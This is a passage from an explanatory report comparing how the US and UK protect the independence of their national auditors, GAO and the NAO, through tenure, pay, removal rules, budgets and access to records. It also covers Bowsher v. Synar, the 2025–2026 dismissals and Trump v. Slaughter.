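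The proposals went into a constitutional reform bill, but the House of Lords dropped them in the rush before the 2010 election, and Parliament passed them in a separate Act the following year. Amyas Morse had already taken office in June 2009 with no limit on his term. The explanatory notes to the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* confirm that the Act cut his term to ten years from that date. The ten-year plan had been public since before his appointment, so this was hardly a reprisal, but it showed that Parliament can shorten a sitting auditor's term by passing an ordinary Act.

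### Pay and pensions

An auditor with a secure post could still come under pressure through pay. Both countries therefore settle most of the money in advance.

In the United States, the law ties the Comptroller General's salary to level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top federal officials. The pension is more unusual, in that someone who completes the term can receive an annuity for life equal to their final salary, under section 772 of title 31 (govinfo, *Annuity of the Comptroller General*). The annuity falls by 0.25 per cent for every full month the person is under 65, so someone who finishes at 60 loses 15 per cent. A Comptroller General who becomes permanently disabled gets full pay after ten years' service, and half pay before that. Those who come from the civil service can keep its ordinary pension instead, but nobody can draw the annuity together with another federal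 pension.

The annuity under section 772 gives the auditor a reason to stay and removes the financial need to find another employer afterwards. Someone who resigns early in good health gets no annuity unless they are at least 70 and have served ten years. Walker left at 56, after nine years, so the incentive does not keep everyone in office.

In Britain, the prime minister and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee agree the auditor's pay before the appointment, under section 13 of the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*. They can include a formula for later increases, so that nobody has to decide on a rise while the auditor is investigating them. The Act forbids performance-based pay. Whoever awarded a bonus could use it to reward a gentle audit while claiming to reward good management. The money comes from the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, under a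 standing authority, so MPs do not vote on it every year.

These rules replaced a link to the pay of a High Court judge. That link protected the auditor's independence, but Tiner thought it compared the job with the wrong profession. The Public Accounts Commission's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Fifteenth Report*, from March 2008, proposed using the pay of the Treasury's top civil servant instead. The Commission wanted the salary to take into account the bonuses that official could earn, without giving the auditor a bonus scheme.

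### Work after leaving

Bourn's successors serve fixed terms, and some will be young enough to want another job afterwards. Ending unlimited tenure therefore created a new risk that a government or an audited company will reward a lenient auditor with a well-paid post.

In 2008 the Commission wanted to ban former auditors for life from any post filled by government appointment and any post in a body the NAO had audited. By December, according to the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 Explanatory Notes*, it was asking for a five-year ban. The Act set the ban at two years. In that period, a former auditor may not hold a Crown appointment, work for or sit on the board of a body whose accounts the Comptroller and Auditor General examines, or sell services to the Crown or such a body. The only exceptions are the equivalent audit posts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

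A lifetime ban would have put off good mid-career candidates. A two-year ban still makes a corrupt bargain risky, because the minister who promised the reward may be gone before the auditor can collect it. A large company is more likely to be around to keep its promise, and the Act is weaker against that risk. The ban does not cover jobs with defence contractors and other private suppliers unless the auditor also examines their accounts. A former auditor only has to consult an adviser before taking the kinds of job that the Commission specifies. The Commission had originally wanted former auditors to follow the advice too.

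Section 703 of the American law has no matching ban on later employment. The law relies more on the pension, which lets a Comptroller General who completes the term turn down later job offers but does not forbid accepting them.

### Who checks a protected auditor?

The protections that stop a government from punishing an auditor for a harsh report can also shelter an auditor who wastes money or runs the office badly. The Public Accounts Commission concluded in 2008 that the National Audit Office's (NAO's) arrangements had given "absolute priority" to independent judgement, at the expense of good governance. The NAO itself described the auditor's former power as "largely unchecked".

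Tiner considered leaving the law unchanged and telling the next auditor what standards the Commission expected. That would have depended on the goodwill of each new officeholder. He also considered giving all the auditor's powers to a board, but saw a "fatal flaw" because the board would be responsible for audit judgements that he thought an individual professional should make. His solution was to let a board oversee the organisation while the auditor kept sole control of the audits.

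The resulting board has nine members. Five are outsiders, including the chair, and the other four are the Comptroller and Auditor General and three NAO employees. The prime minister and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee must agree on the board's chair, as they must on the Comptroller and Auditor General. The Public Accounts Commission appoints the other outsiders.

Under the NAO's memorandum of July 2008, the board could question the auditor's choice of studies but could not block one or demand another. The auditor would set the budget for audits required or authorised by statute, and that budget would have first claim on the NAO's money. The board would have the final say over other activities, including international work. It would therefore have much more control over the kind of spending that had caused Bourn's troubles than over the audits. The chair would not comment publicly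 on audit findings.

Heald opposed the plan, pointing out that responsibility for the NAO's corporate plan and budget request would pass from the auditor to the board. This is a reasonable worry, because a board that underfunds the whole organisation can weaken its audits without forbidding any of them. The first claim on resources reduces that danger but cannot help much if the total is too small.

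The Commission also appoints the NAO's external auditor, so the NAO does not choose who examines its accounts. The accounting firm Crowe's *2025 value for money governance review* (2026) examined how the NAO is governed and went to both the Commission and the NAO's board.

GAO's inspector general audits the agency and investigates fraud and abuse within it. Under section 705 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, the Comptroller General appoints, supervises and can dismiss the inspector general. This is close to the arrangement that legislative audit is supposed to avoid, because an inspector general who found that the Comptroller General had misused travel money would be reporting on their own boss.

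The law gives the inspector general some protection. The inspector general must keep Congress informed of serious problems, and the Comptroller General must send both chambers detailed written reasons at least 30 days before dismissing or transferring the inspector general. Congress therefore has time to object, but section 705 gives it no power to stop the dismissal.

Letting a congressional commission appoint the inspector general would remove the conflict of interest, but it could give the majority in Congress a way to harass a Comptroller General whose reports it disliked. An inspector who asks why GAO spent so much on one investigation may be looking for waste or trying to discourage the next one. If Congress made that change, it would need a rule like the British one, which lets outsiders examine how the office is run but not decide what it audits or concludes.

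## Who can remove the auditor

The president nominates the Comptroller General but cannot dismiss one under the statute. Congress can do so by impeachment or by joint resolution. In Britain, the monarch can remove the auditor only if both Houses of Parliament request it. Neither legislature has ever removed an auditor in these ways.

### The American rule

Section 703 of title 31 of the U.S. Code sets out both American routes. Impeachment is the ordinary constitutional procedure, in which the House charges an officer with treason, bribery or other "high Crimes and Misdemeanors" and the Senate tries the case. Congress can also pass a joint resolution, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and only for one of five causes:

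- permanent disability
- inefficiency
- neglect of duty
- malfeasance
- a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude

Descriptions of GAO often mention only the joint resolution. This omission matters because the two removal routes need different numbers of votes. The table assumes full attendance and no vacant seats.

| Route | President's position | House votes (of 435) | Senate votes (of 100) |
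|---|---|---|---|
| Joint resolution | Signs it | 218 | 51, or 60 if opponents prolong the debate |
| Joint resolution | Vetoes it | 290 | 67 |
| Impeachment and conviction | No role | 218 | 67 |

If the president wants to keep the auditor, impeachment takes 72 fewer votes in the House than a joint resolution and the same number in the Senate. But a joint resolution allows wider grounds for removal, such as inefficiency, which is not a high crime. If the president also wants the auditor removed, a joint resolution needs only simple majorities, though the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate. The auditor is therefore least protected when one party controls the White House and both chambers, which is also when the auditor's criticism embarrasses all three.

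The first bill, which President Wilson vetoed in 1920, let Congress remove the auditor by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but does not go to the president. Wilson objected that the power to remove an officer goes with the power to appoint one. The 1921 Act instead required a joint resolution, which does go to the president, so a president can now veto a removal but still cannot remove the auditor alone.

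The 1921 Act also provided that a Comptroller General could be removed for no other cause and "in no other manner". The drafters who reworded the law in 1982 dropped this wording as surplus, so section 703 no longer expressly forbids the president to dismiss a Comptroller General. A lawyer for the president could argue that the omission permits dismissal, citing *Shurtleff v. United States* (1903), in which the Supreme Court held that a law listing causes for dismissal did not by itself stop the president from dismissing an officer for other reasons. But Congress declared that the 1982 rewording made no change of substance, and a court would probably read the old limit back into the text.

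### The British rule

Under section 14 of the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the monarch may remove the Comptroller and Auditor General on an address of both Houses of Parliament. The Act lists no grounds for removal and requires no hearing, and a simple majority in each House is enough. Britain protects its senior judges by a similar procedure, which Parliament has used only once, against the Irish judge Sir Jonah Barrington in 1830.

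The chair of the Public Accounts Committee must agree to an appointment but not to a removal. A removal instead needs the agreement of the House of Lords, which has no part in appointments. No party has had a majority there since most hereditary peers left in 1999, so a government that controls the Commons would still have to persuade peers outside its own ranks.

The Commons can eventually override the Lords on most bills but not on addresses, so the Lords' refusal of an address would be final. A determined government would still have two options, both conspicuous. It could pass a bill ending the auditor's term early, which would take about a year if the Lords resisted, or the prime minister could appoint enough new peers to win the vote.

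On paper, the British auditor is easier to remove. A British government with enough support in the Lords could dismiss an auditor for writing harsh reports, without alleging any other reason. In the United States, a president and Congress acting together would have to allege one of the five causes and let the auditor answer in public. This requirement gives the American auditor real but modest extra protection, because one of the causes, "inefficiency", is vague, and no court has ruled on what it means for a Comptroller General.

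The American rule is much harder to use when the president and Congress disagree. Britain seldom has this kind of disagreement, because a government that loses the confidence of the Commons normally falls. Its auditor is protected more by the Lords and by the political damage a government would suffer from an open attack. That damage would be smaller if the auditor were already in disgrace. Bourn left in 2008 after the row over his expenses, without either House voting on an address to remove him.

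### *Bowsher v. Synar*

The American removal rule had been in force for 65 years when it led to part of a major budget law being struck down. The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its Senate sponsors, set yearly limits on the federal deficit, falling to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too large, the Act triggered automatic spending cuts.

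The directors of OMB and the Congressional Budget Office estimated the deficit and calculated the cuts needed in each programme. They sent their figures to the Comptroller General, who reviewed them and reported his own conclusions to the president. The president then had to order the cuts in that report unchanged, unless Congress reduced the deficit some other way in time. The first order, in February 1986, cut $11.7 billion.

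Mike Synar, a Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who had voted against the Act, challenged it in court. The defendant was Charles Bowsher, then Comptroller General. In July 1986 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that Congress could not give Bowsher the job the Act assigned him.

Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for five of the seven. He reasoned that Congress may not keep a power to remove officers who execute the law, except by impeachment, because that power would let it control how they carried out the law after passing it. The 1921 Act let Congress remove the Comptroller General for causes that Burger thought broad enough to cover many kinds of disobedience. Congress had never used the power, but Burger did not think that mattered, because officers have reason to obey whoever can dismiss them, which the lower court had called a "here-and-now subservience".

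Finally, Burger argued that the work under the 1985 Act was executive, because the Comptroller General had to interpret the Act and decide what cuts it required, and the president then had to obey. So an agent of Congress was executing the law, and that part of the Act was invalid.

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Thurgood Marshall, reached the same result without relying on the removal clause. He thought the Comptroller General was an agent of Congress because of the many duties the office performs for it. Congress can make policy for the whole country only by passing a bill in both chambers and presenting it to the president, and Stevens concluded that it could not avoid those steps by handing the decision to its agent.

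Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the majority had greatly exaggerated a remote threat. Congress could remove the Comptroller General only for one of the listed causes, and it needed either the president's signature or two thirds of both chambers, as it would to pass any law. White argued that an officer so hard to dismiss was in practice independent of Congress. He called the majority's view of the separation of powers "distressingly formalistic". He also saw nothing wrong with Congress having someone other than the president work out how much the government could spend, since Congress decides on spending.

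Justice Harry Blackmun dissented over the remedy. Even if the removal clause and the new powers were incompatible, he did not see why the Court should strike down the powers. Congress had never used the clause and had just passed the 1985 Act to deal with an urgent problem, so he would have struck down the clause if Congress ever tried to use it. The majority replied that Congress had already chosen otherwise, because the Act included a fallback procedure in case a court rejected the Comptroller General's role. Burger also doubted that Congress would have wanted an auditor whom it could not remove and who might then come under the president's control.

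White better described how a Comptroller General is likely to behave. Removal takes either an unlikely agreement between Congress and the president or an even less likely supermajority against the president, so an auditor who worries about dismissal doesn't have to do what congressional leaders want from day to day. But the majority's rule is the law. Under it, an American officer whom Congress can remove may investigate the executive and report on it, but may not give it orders.

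This is a rule of American constitutional law, and other countries need not follow it. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General controlled the release of public money while Parliament had the power to remove him, and British courts had no ground to object. There is still a practical reason to keep the two roles apart. An auditor who decides which programmes to cut will later have to audit the results, and will have a reason to find that the cuts worked.

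After the ruling, Congress used the fallback procedure to pass the first round of cuts again as an ordinary law. In 1987 it gave OMB the final say over later cuts. This satisfied the Constitution because the president could dismiss OMB's director, but it left the calculation to an agency with a political interest in the result.

### Officials the president has dismissed

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit and investigate federal agencies from inside. The law allowed him to remove them but required him to give Congress detailed reasons 30 days beforehand. He gave no such notice, and the dismissals, sent by email, took effect immediately.

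Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal district judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. If she had reinstated them, he could have sent Congress the notice, waited 30 days and dismissed them again. The notice requirement could delay a removal and embarrass a president, but it did not give the inspectors general a right to stay.

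The Librarian of Congress seemed better protected from removal, because the Library, like GAO, formally belongs to the legislative branch. Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, on 8 May 2025 and later named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. Two days after Hayden's dismissal, the White House personnel office emailed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, to tell her that she had been dismissed too. According to the Supreme Court news site SCOTUSblog, her office had just released a draft report on artificial intelligence with recommendations that Trump reportedly disliked.

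The president appoints the Librarian with the Senate's consent, and the Librarian appoints the Register. The law gives the Librarian a ten-year term but contains no rule on removal. Perlmutter argued in court that Blanche was not validly in charge of the Library and could not dismiss her.

A district judge refused to reinstate Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, while her case continued, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one. According to Roll Call's *Appeals court halts firing of Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter* (2025), the dissenting judge, Justin Walker, compared her to a member of the National Labor Relations Board whom the Supreme Court had allowed Trump to remove during a lawsuit. Walker thought both exercised executive power. On this view, whether the president can remove an officer depends more on the officer's work than on the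 branch the office formally belongs to.

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court let Perlmutter stay in her job temporarily, in a two-sentence order. The Court said this was "not a ruling on the merits" (Roll Call, *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*, 2026), so it left open whether a president can dismiss officials of the Library. Reid, in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*, guessed that the justices hoped a new permanent Librarian or a new law would make it unnecessary to decide the question. The administration has since asked the appeals court again to let it remove her (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

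Congress has also relied on the president to dismiss one of its own officers, the Architect of the Capitol. President Joe Biden removed him at Congress's request after an inspector general reported ethical and administrative violations. Congress then gave itself the power to appoint and remove the Architect. In June 2026 the House passed the *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act*, which would make similar changes for the Librarian of Congress and some other legislative officers. First Branch Forecast's *Big Changes for the Library of Congress and Government Publishing Office* notes that the bill leaves out the Comptroller General, whose existing protections are stronger.

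### What the Supreme Court decided in 2026

A statute limits the removal of the Comptroller General, but not of the Librarian of Congress. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down a similar limit for another agency.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", all of which are also grounds for removing the Comptroller General. He alleged none of these and told the two commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

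In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, who can be responsible for its use only if he can dismiss the people who help him exercise it. The commission makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court, and the majority held that these are all executive powers. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the commissioners.

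Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the early history is much less clear than the majority claimed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of commissions without cause.

The same day, the Court ruled the other way in *Trump v. Cook*, which concerned a governor of the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history, while Roll Call describes it more narrowly, as requiring some process before a dismissal. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that a month later a district judge upheld protections for some lower-ranking officials,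 in the first case to consider the question after *Slaughter*. That ruling does little to protect the Comptroller General, whose only superior is Congress or, on the broadest view of presidential power, the president.

*Slaughter* concerned only the FTC, so its effect on GAO has to be inferred. The most helpful passage for GAO is Roberts's statement that Congress may still create "independent agencies to assist it with its functions". He also repeated the distinction in *Buckley v. Valeo* between gathering information, which can be a way of helping Congress, and deciding whether to sue, which is executive. Auditing the departments and reporting to Congress fits easily into the first category.

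Other parts of the opinion are less helpful. GAO can sue over impoundments, though Rosenberg (2026) notes in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* that it has not used this power against this administration. The majority also discussed the Comptroller of the Treasury, whose powers passed to GAO in 1921. Defenders of independent agencies have long cited James Madison's 1789 remarks as evidence that Congress could protect this officer from the president. Roberts replied that Madison had proposed a fixed term during which the president could still dismiss the Comptroller. GAO would therefore find it hard to claim a historical exception like the Federal Reserve's.

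The same distinction would apply to a federal auditor of AGI developers. An auditor who could order a company to stop training a model, or fine it for refusing, would be enforcing the law against a private party, and after *Slaughter* Congress probably could not restrict the president's power to fire that auditor. An auditor who only inspected the company and reported to Congress would have a much better chance of keeping protection from removal.

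### Could a president dismiss the Comptroller General?

People who want to curb GAO disagree about whether its head, the Comptroller General, is an executive or a legislative officer. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, argues that GAO is an executive agency because it audits contractors, decides disputes over federal contracts and can go to court to enforce subpoenas. It concludes that the limit on the president's power to dismiss the Comptroller General is unconstitutional. *The GAO’s deep state double standard*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, instead treats the Comptroller General as a legislative officer and relies on *Bowsher* to argue that such an officer should not enforce the impoundment law.

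A court could not accept both arguments in full. If the Comptroller General is an executive officer, the president may be able to dismiss them but would have little basis to object to the office exercising executive power. If the Comptroller General belongs to Congress, the president cannot dismiss them, but GAO may have to give up some powers. A dismissal would be awkward to defend because OMB has long maintained that GAO is a legislative office and so has no authority over the executive branch, according to Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor*.

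Some observers who are not hostile to GAO also see a danger in its mixture of roles. The NYU Law Democracy Project's *Insulating Legislative Agencies* (2026) draws on the legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell, who calls bodies like GAO "boundary" institutions. GAO works for Congress, but the president appoints its head and it rules on about a thousand contract disputes a year. A president could therefore argue that GAO is just another independent agency with executive duties.

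The R Street Institute's *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process* takes the opposite view. It reads *Bowsher* as settling that the Comptroller General is a legislative officer, and says that GAO does not independently enforce the law. The reading of *Bowsher* is sound, and *Slaughter* cites the case with approval. But on enforcement, the paper overlooks GAO's power to sue, which is the hardest of the office's powers to reconcile with legislative status.

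If a court did find a conflict, it could strike down either GAO's power to sue or the Comptroller General's protection from removal. In *Bowsher* the Court removed the power at issue and left the Comptroller General's protection alone. If a court followed that approach, GAO might lose its power to sue but keep a secure head. *Slaughter* instead removed the protection and left the FTC's powers alone, which a footnote describes as the usual remedy for an invalid removal clause. Under that remedy GAO would keep its power to sue, but the president could dismiss its head for using it.

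The *Bowsher* remedy seems the better fit. GAO has done most of its work for a century without suing anyone over impoundments, whereas Congress created GAO to avoid having an auditor whom the president can dismiss. Congress could also settle the matter in advance by repealing GAO's power to sue, or by stating in the law that a court that finds a conflict should strike down that power first. Repeal would take away GAO's only direct way to challenge an impoundment in court.

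A president might dismiss the Comptroller General before a court decides whether the dismissal is legal. Slaughter lost her job in March 2025, and the Supreme Court did not issue its final ruling until 15 months later, letting her dismissal stand in the meantime. The inspectors general won their legal argument but did not get their jobs back. Perlmutter has kept hers during the litigation, but only because an appeals court intervened. A dismissed Comptroller General could likewise win eventually but be out of office while GAO was working on the reports that had led to the dismissal.

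But a president would gain less from such a dismissal at GAO than at the Library, because the White House has no legal power to choose GAO's acting head. The Senate has not confirmed a deputy Comptroller General since the Nixon administration, and an internal GAO memo names the chief operating officer as next in line, according to Roll Call. *The changing of GAO's guard*, by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), argues that this arrangement lets GAO keep working without fear of reprisal, but cites the Library of Congress as a warning that a president may ignore such rules.

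Trump did not try to dismiss Dodaro, even when GAO found that the administration had broken the impoundment law. This is weak evidence that the protection works, because Dodaro's term was due to end within a year.

If the Senate confirms Ueland, the same protection will cover him. The Democratic Congress that takes office in January could remove him only with Trump's signature, a two-thirds vote in both chambers, or an impeachment conviction by 67 senators. A Democrat elected president in 2028 might then want to use America First Legal's argument.

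## Budget, choice of work and access to records

A Comptroller General whom nobody can dismiss can still lose the staff, the choice of subjects and the records that an audit needs. Taking these away is also easier than removing the auditor. Congress sets GAO's budget every year by ordinary vote, and a department can withhold a file by not answering a letter requesting it.

### GAO's budget

Congress sets GAO's budget, and the executive has little direct control over it. GAO writes its own budget request, which the president must pass to Congress unchanged (Congressional Research Service, *Legislative Branch*, 2026). OMB releases most agencies' funds in instalments, but legislative agencies such as GAO schedule their own spending.

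Congress made its deepest cuts to GAO's budget in the 1990s, reducing it by about a third after inflation between fiscal years 1992 and 1997. Much of the reduction came after Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and told GAO to shrink by a quarter over two years. GAO closed field offices and almost stopped hiring, and its staff fell from about 5,300 in 1992 to about 3,300 by the end of the decade. Bowsher's fifteen-year term protected his own job but not the jobs of his staff.

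Republicans had long complained that GAO leaned towards the Democrats, who had controlled the House for forty years and so had requested much of GAO's work. Resentment probably contributed to the cuts but can't fully explain them. The cuts began under a Democratic Congress, and in 1995 the new Republican majority also cut its own committee staffs by about a third and closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science.

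The proposal for fiscal year 2026 is harder to explain as general thrift, because it would have cut GAO's budget by a much larger share than the bill's total spending. In June 2025 a House subcommittee approved $415.4 million for GAO, 49 per cent less than it was then receiving, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). The bill as a whole would have reduced spending by 5 per cent. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, David Valadao, said that Congress should "lead by example" in saving money. An opponent of the bill replied that the only plausible explanation was anger at GAO's findings about withheld funds.

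The Senate Appropriations Committee, which Republicans also controlled, kept GAO at $811.9 million (Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts*, 2025). The two chambers had not agreed on a bill when the fiscal year began on 1 October, and many legislative agencies had to suspend work for six weeks. The law that ended the shutdown on 12 November gave GAO the Senate's figure.

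| Fiscal year | GAO's request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Over $915 million | $415.4 million | $811.9 million | $811.9 million |
| 2027 | $860.1 million | $611.9 million | About $860 million | Not yet decided |

GAO received the same basic funding in 2024 and 2025. By the price index that the Congressional Research Service uses, that funding lost about 4 per cent of its real value over two years.

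For 2027 the House Appropriations Committee has proposed cutting GAO's budget by $200 million, or 24.6 per cent. The committee's bill would reduce total spending by only $93 million, so the rest of the bill's spending would grow by about $107 million. The committee's Democrats say that the cut would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs at GAO. The committee voted 33 to 27 against restoring some of the money. It also rejected a proposal to give GAO unspent funds from OMB.

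In November, Heller's *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026) reported on a rival draft that would give GAO nearly 6 per cent more than in 2026, almost exactly what it asked for. A stopgap law funds the government at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026).

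The House bill would also forbid GAO to spend money on a suit for the release of impounded funds unless both chambers first passed a resolution authorising the suit. The power to sue would remain in the statute, but GAO could not use it against a president whose party controlled either chamber and wanted to protect him. An amendment to delete the condition failed by 28 votes to 34.

GAO has avoided the House's cuts so far because the Senate disagreed with them. Spending bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, while confirming GAO's head takes a simple majority, so the minority party has more influence over GAO's budget than over who leads it. But the 60-vote requirement also makes a deadlock more likely, and an auditor that depends on annual funding may then have to stop work.

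### How Parliament funds the NAO

In Britain, the Treasury controls departmental spending and the government normally controls the Commons, so the executive could easily have had more influence over the auditor's budget. Section 23 of the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* sets a separate process for that budget. Each year the NAO and the Comptroller and Auditor General jointly estimate the resources the office will need, including those for the auditor's statutory work. The auditor and the NAO's chair submit the estimate to the Public Accounts Commission, which reviews it and lays it before the House of Commons with any changes it considers appropriate. Parliament then approves the money.

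The Commission must consider any advice from the Treasury or the Public Accounts Committee but does not have to follow it. The Treasury therefore cannot set its own auditor's budget, though it can argue for a smaller one.

The Commission consists of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, the Leader of the House of Commons, who is a minister, and seven other MPs who cannot be ministers. Government supporters can still hold a majority of the seats. The Commission's narrow job protects the auditor's budget more than its membership does, because members look after only one institution and have to defend any cut to it. The American subcommittees that fund GAO also pay for the Capitol Police, the Library of Congress and the upkeep of the Capitol, so they can take money from the auditor and spend it on something they may value more.

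A separate funding route does not guarantee a generous budget. After 2010, the NAO reduced its own costs while the government was cutting departments' spending. An auditor who tells departments to find savings is badly placed to ask for an exemption. The annual vote affects how many people are available to carry out the audits, but not the auditor's own salary.

### Who decides what to audit

An auditor with enough money can still audit the wrong subjects. Under section 717 of title 31, the Comptroller General can start a GAO evaluation of a federal programme, either chamber of Congress can order one, or a committee with jurisdiction over the programme can request one. Congress also requires particular audits by law.

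GAO does these mandatory audits first. It then takes up requests from committee leaders, giving the senior minority member's requests the same priority as the chair's. Requests from individual members come last, and GAO seldom assigns staff to them. GAO therefore spends most of its capacity on work someone in Congress asked for, which leaves relatively little for subjects the Comptroller General chooses.

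Legislators are more likely to read and use a report they requested. Requests also help the minority party, which cannot issue committee subpoenas against a president, because its senior members can ask GAO to investigate.

Their requests also expose GAO to the charge of working for one party. The executive branch has recently used this as a reason not to cooperate. In May 2026 GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told staff that some agencies were denying GAO's authority because the request came from a committee's senior minority member, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. The senior minority members were all Democrats at the time.

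The agencies are partly right, because Section 717 refers to requests from a committee, not from a single member. But it also lets the Comptroller General start an evaluation without any request, so GAO can adopt a minority member's idea as its own. GAO's right to records depends on the Comptroller General's duties, regardless of who suggested the work.

A more serious weakness is that Congress may not ask about programmes that both parties want to leave alone. The Comptroller General can audit them without a request, but only with staff who are not busy with mandatory work. A budget cut would therefore reduce these audits first, even if no one in Congress had mentioned them.

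Britain's auditor has "complete discretion" over whether and how to carry out a value-for-money study. The 2011 Act requires the auditor to consider proposals from the Public Accounts Committee, but neither the committee nor a minister can order or stop a study. This arrangement comes much closer to the Mexico Declaration's standard.

The drawback is that Parliament has to rely on one person's judgement for up to ten years. An auditor could leave defence contracts out of the programme of studies because they seem dull, or to avoid a quarrel with the Treasury. MPs can complain, but they cannot force the auditor to examine a subject. They do have some practical influence, because the committee holds hearings on the auditor's reports and an auditor who ignored its interests would soon have a smaller audience. The 1983 Act also bars the auditor from questioning whether a department's policy objectives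 are worth pursuing, though the auditor may examine how well the department pursues them.

### GAO's right to federal records

On paper, GAO's access to federal records is very broad. Section 716, printed in the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, requires every agency to give the Comptroller General whatever information the office needs about its duties, powers, activities, organisation and finances. If an agency does not hand over a record within a reasonable time, the law provides a series of steps:

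1. The Comptroller General sends the head of the agency a written demand, citing GAO's legal authority and its reason for wanting the record.
2. The agency head has 20 days to respond, and must describe any record the agency is withholding and explain why.
3. If GAO still hasn't seen the record, the Comptroller General may report the refusal to the president, the director of OMB, the attorney general, the agency head and Congress.
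4. The president or the director of OMB then has 20 days in which to block a lawsuit by issuing a certificate.
5. If neither does so, the Comptroller General may sue the agency head in the federal district court in Washington. If the court orders the agency head to produce the record, it can punish disobedience as contempt.

GAO can therefore go to court about 40 days after its demand, provided that no exemption applies.

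The certificate in the fourth step can cover only records that the government could withhold from the public under freedom of information law, as internal advice or law enforcement material. Disclosure must also be reasonably expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government". The president or the director of OMB must sign the certificate personally and explain it completely. This makes it awkward to use, but GAO also audits OMB, and nothing in section 716 stops the director from issuing a certificate for OMB's own files.

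Even without a certificate, GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO.

Under these exemptions, GAO cannot sue to make an agency provide information, but the agency still has a general duty to provide it. An agency that relies on an exemption may therefore still be breaking the law. Only certain confidential spending falls outside that duty.

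Agencies often worry that an auditor will leak what it sees. Section 716 requires GAO to keep each record as confidential as the agency must, and GAO's employees face the same penalties for unauthorised disclosure as the agency's employees.

### *Walker v. Cheney*

GAO has once followed this procedure as far as suing a federal official, and it lost. In January 2001 President George W. Bush set up a group under Vice President Dick Cheney to draw up an energy policy. Two senior House Democrats, Henry Waxman and John Dingell, asked GAO to find out who the group had met with and what it had cost. Cheney's office supplied a few dozen pages about costs but refused to say who had attended the group's meetings.

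David Walker, then Comptroller General, sent a formal demand in July 2001 and reported the refusal in August. He also narrowed the request, dropping minutes and notes of the meetings. Neither Bush nor the director of OMB issued a certificate. Cheney's lawyers argued instead that GAO had no authority to investigate the group and that the demand intruded on the president's constitutional right to confidential advice. Walker sued in February 2002.

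Judge John Bates dismissed the case that December without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. He ruled that Walker lacked standing to sue because he had not shown a concrete injury of his own. Walker had no personal stake in the documents, and Bates thought the harm to Congress, which might need the information to make laws, was too vague. He also noted that neither chamber had authorised the suit and that no committee had subpoenaed the records.

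This was a strange result for a law designed to enforce access. In 1980 Congress had expressly given the Comptroller General the right to sue, and it is not obvious why it should also have to approve each lawsuit. But the Supreme Court had ruled in 1997 that individual members of Congress could not sue over a loss of legislative power, and Bates was reluctant to let an agent of Congress sue when its members could not.

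Walker did not appeal. A district judge's decision does not bind other judges, but a defeat in the appeals court would have governed later cases in Washington, where GAO has to bring them. AllGov's *Government Accountability Office (GAO)* notes that the ruling still left GAO's power in doubt and led some Democrats to propose legislation to restore it.

Congress did not change the law until January 2017, when it added a clause to section 716 expressly authorising the Comptroller General to obtain the records needed for the office's duties, "including through the bringing of civil actions". Under the clause, courts must treat this authorisation as continuing until Congress repeals it.

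The amendment answers Bates's point about authorisation, because Congress has now backed such lawsuits. It may not be enough, because the Constitution requires a concrete injury and Congress cannot abolish that requirement by statute. GAO would have to argue that withholding records from Congress's auditor injures Congress itself, and that Congress has chosen the auditor to sue on its behalf. That argument is reasonable but risky, because if GAO lost again, every agency would know that it could ignore a demand.

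### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

At a staff meeting in May 2026, leaders of the Government Accountability Office described "significant access issues" since President Trump's return to office. They singled out the Office of Management and Budget, the Small Business Administration and the departments of Housing, Commerce and Education. Some agencies had not acknowledged that an audit was taking place.

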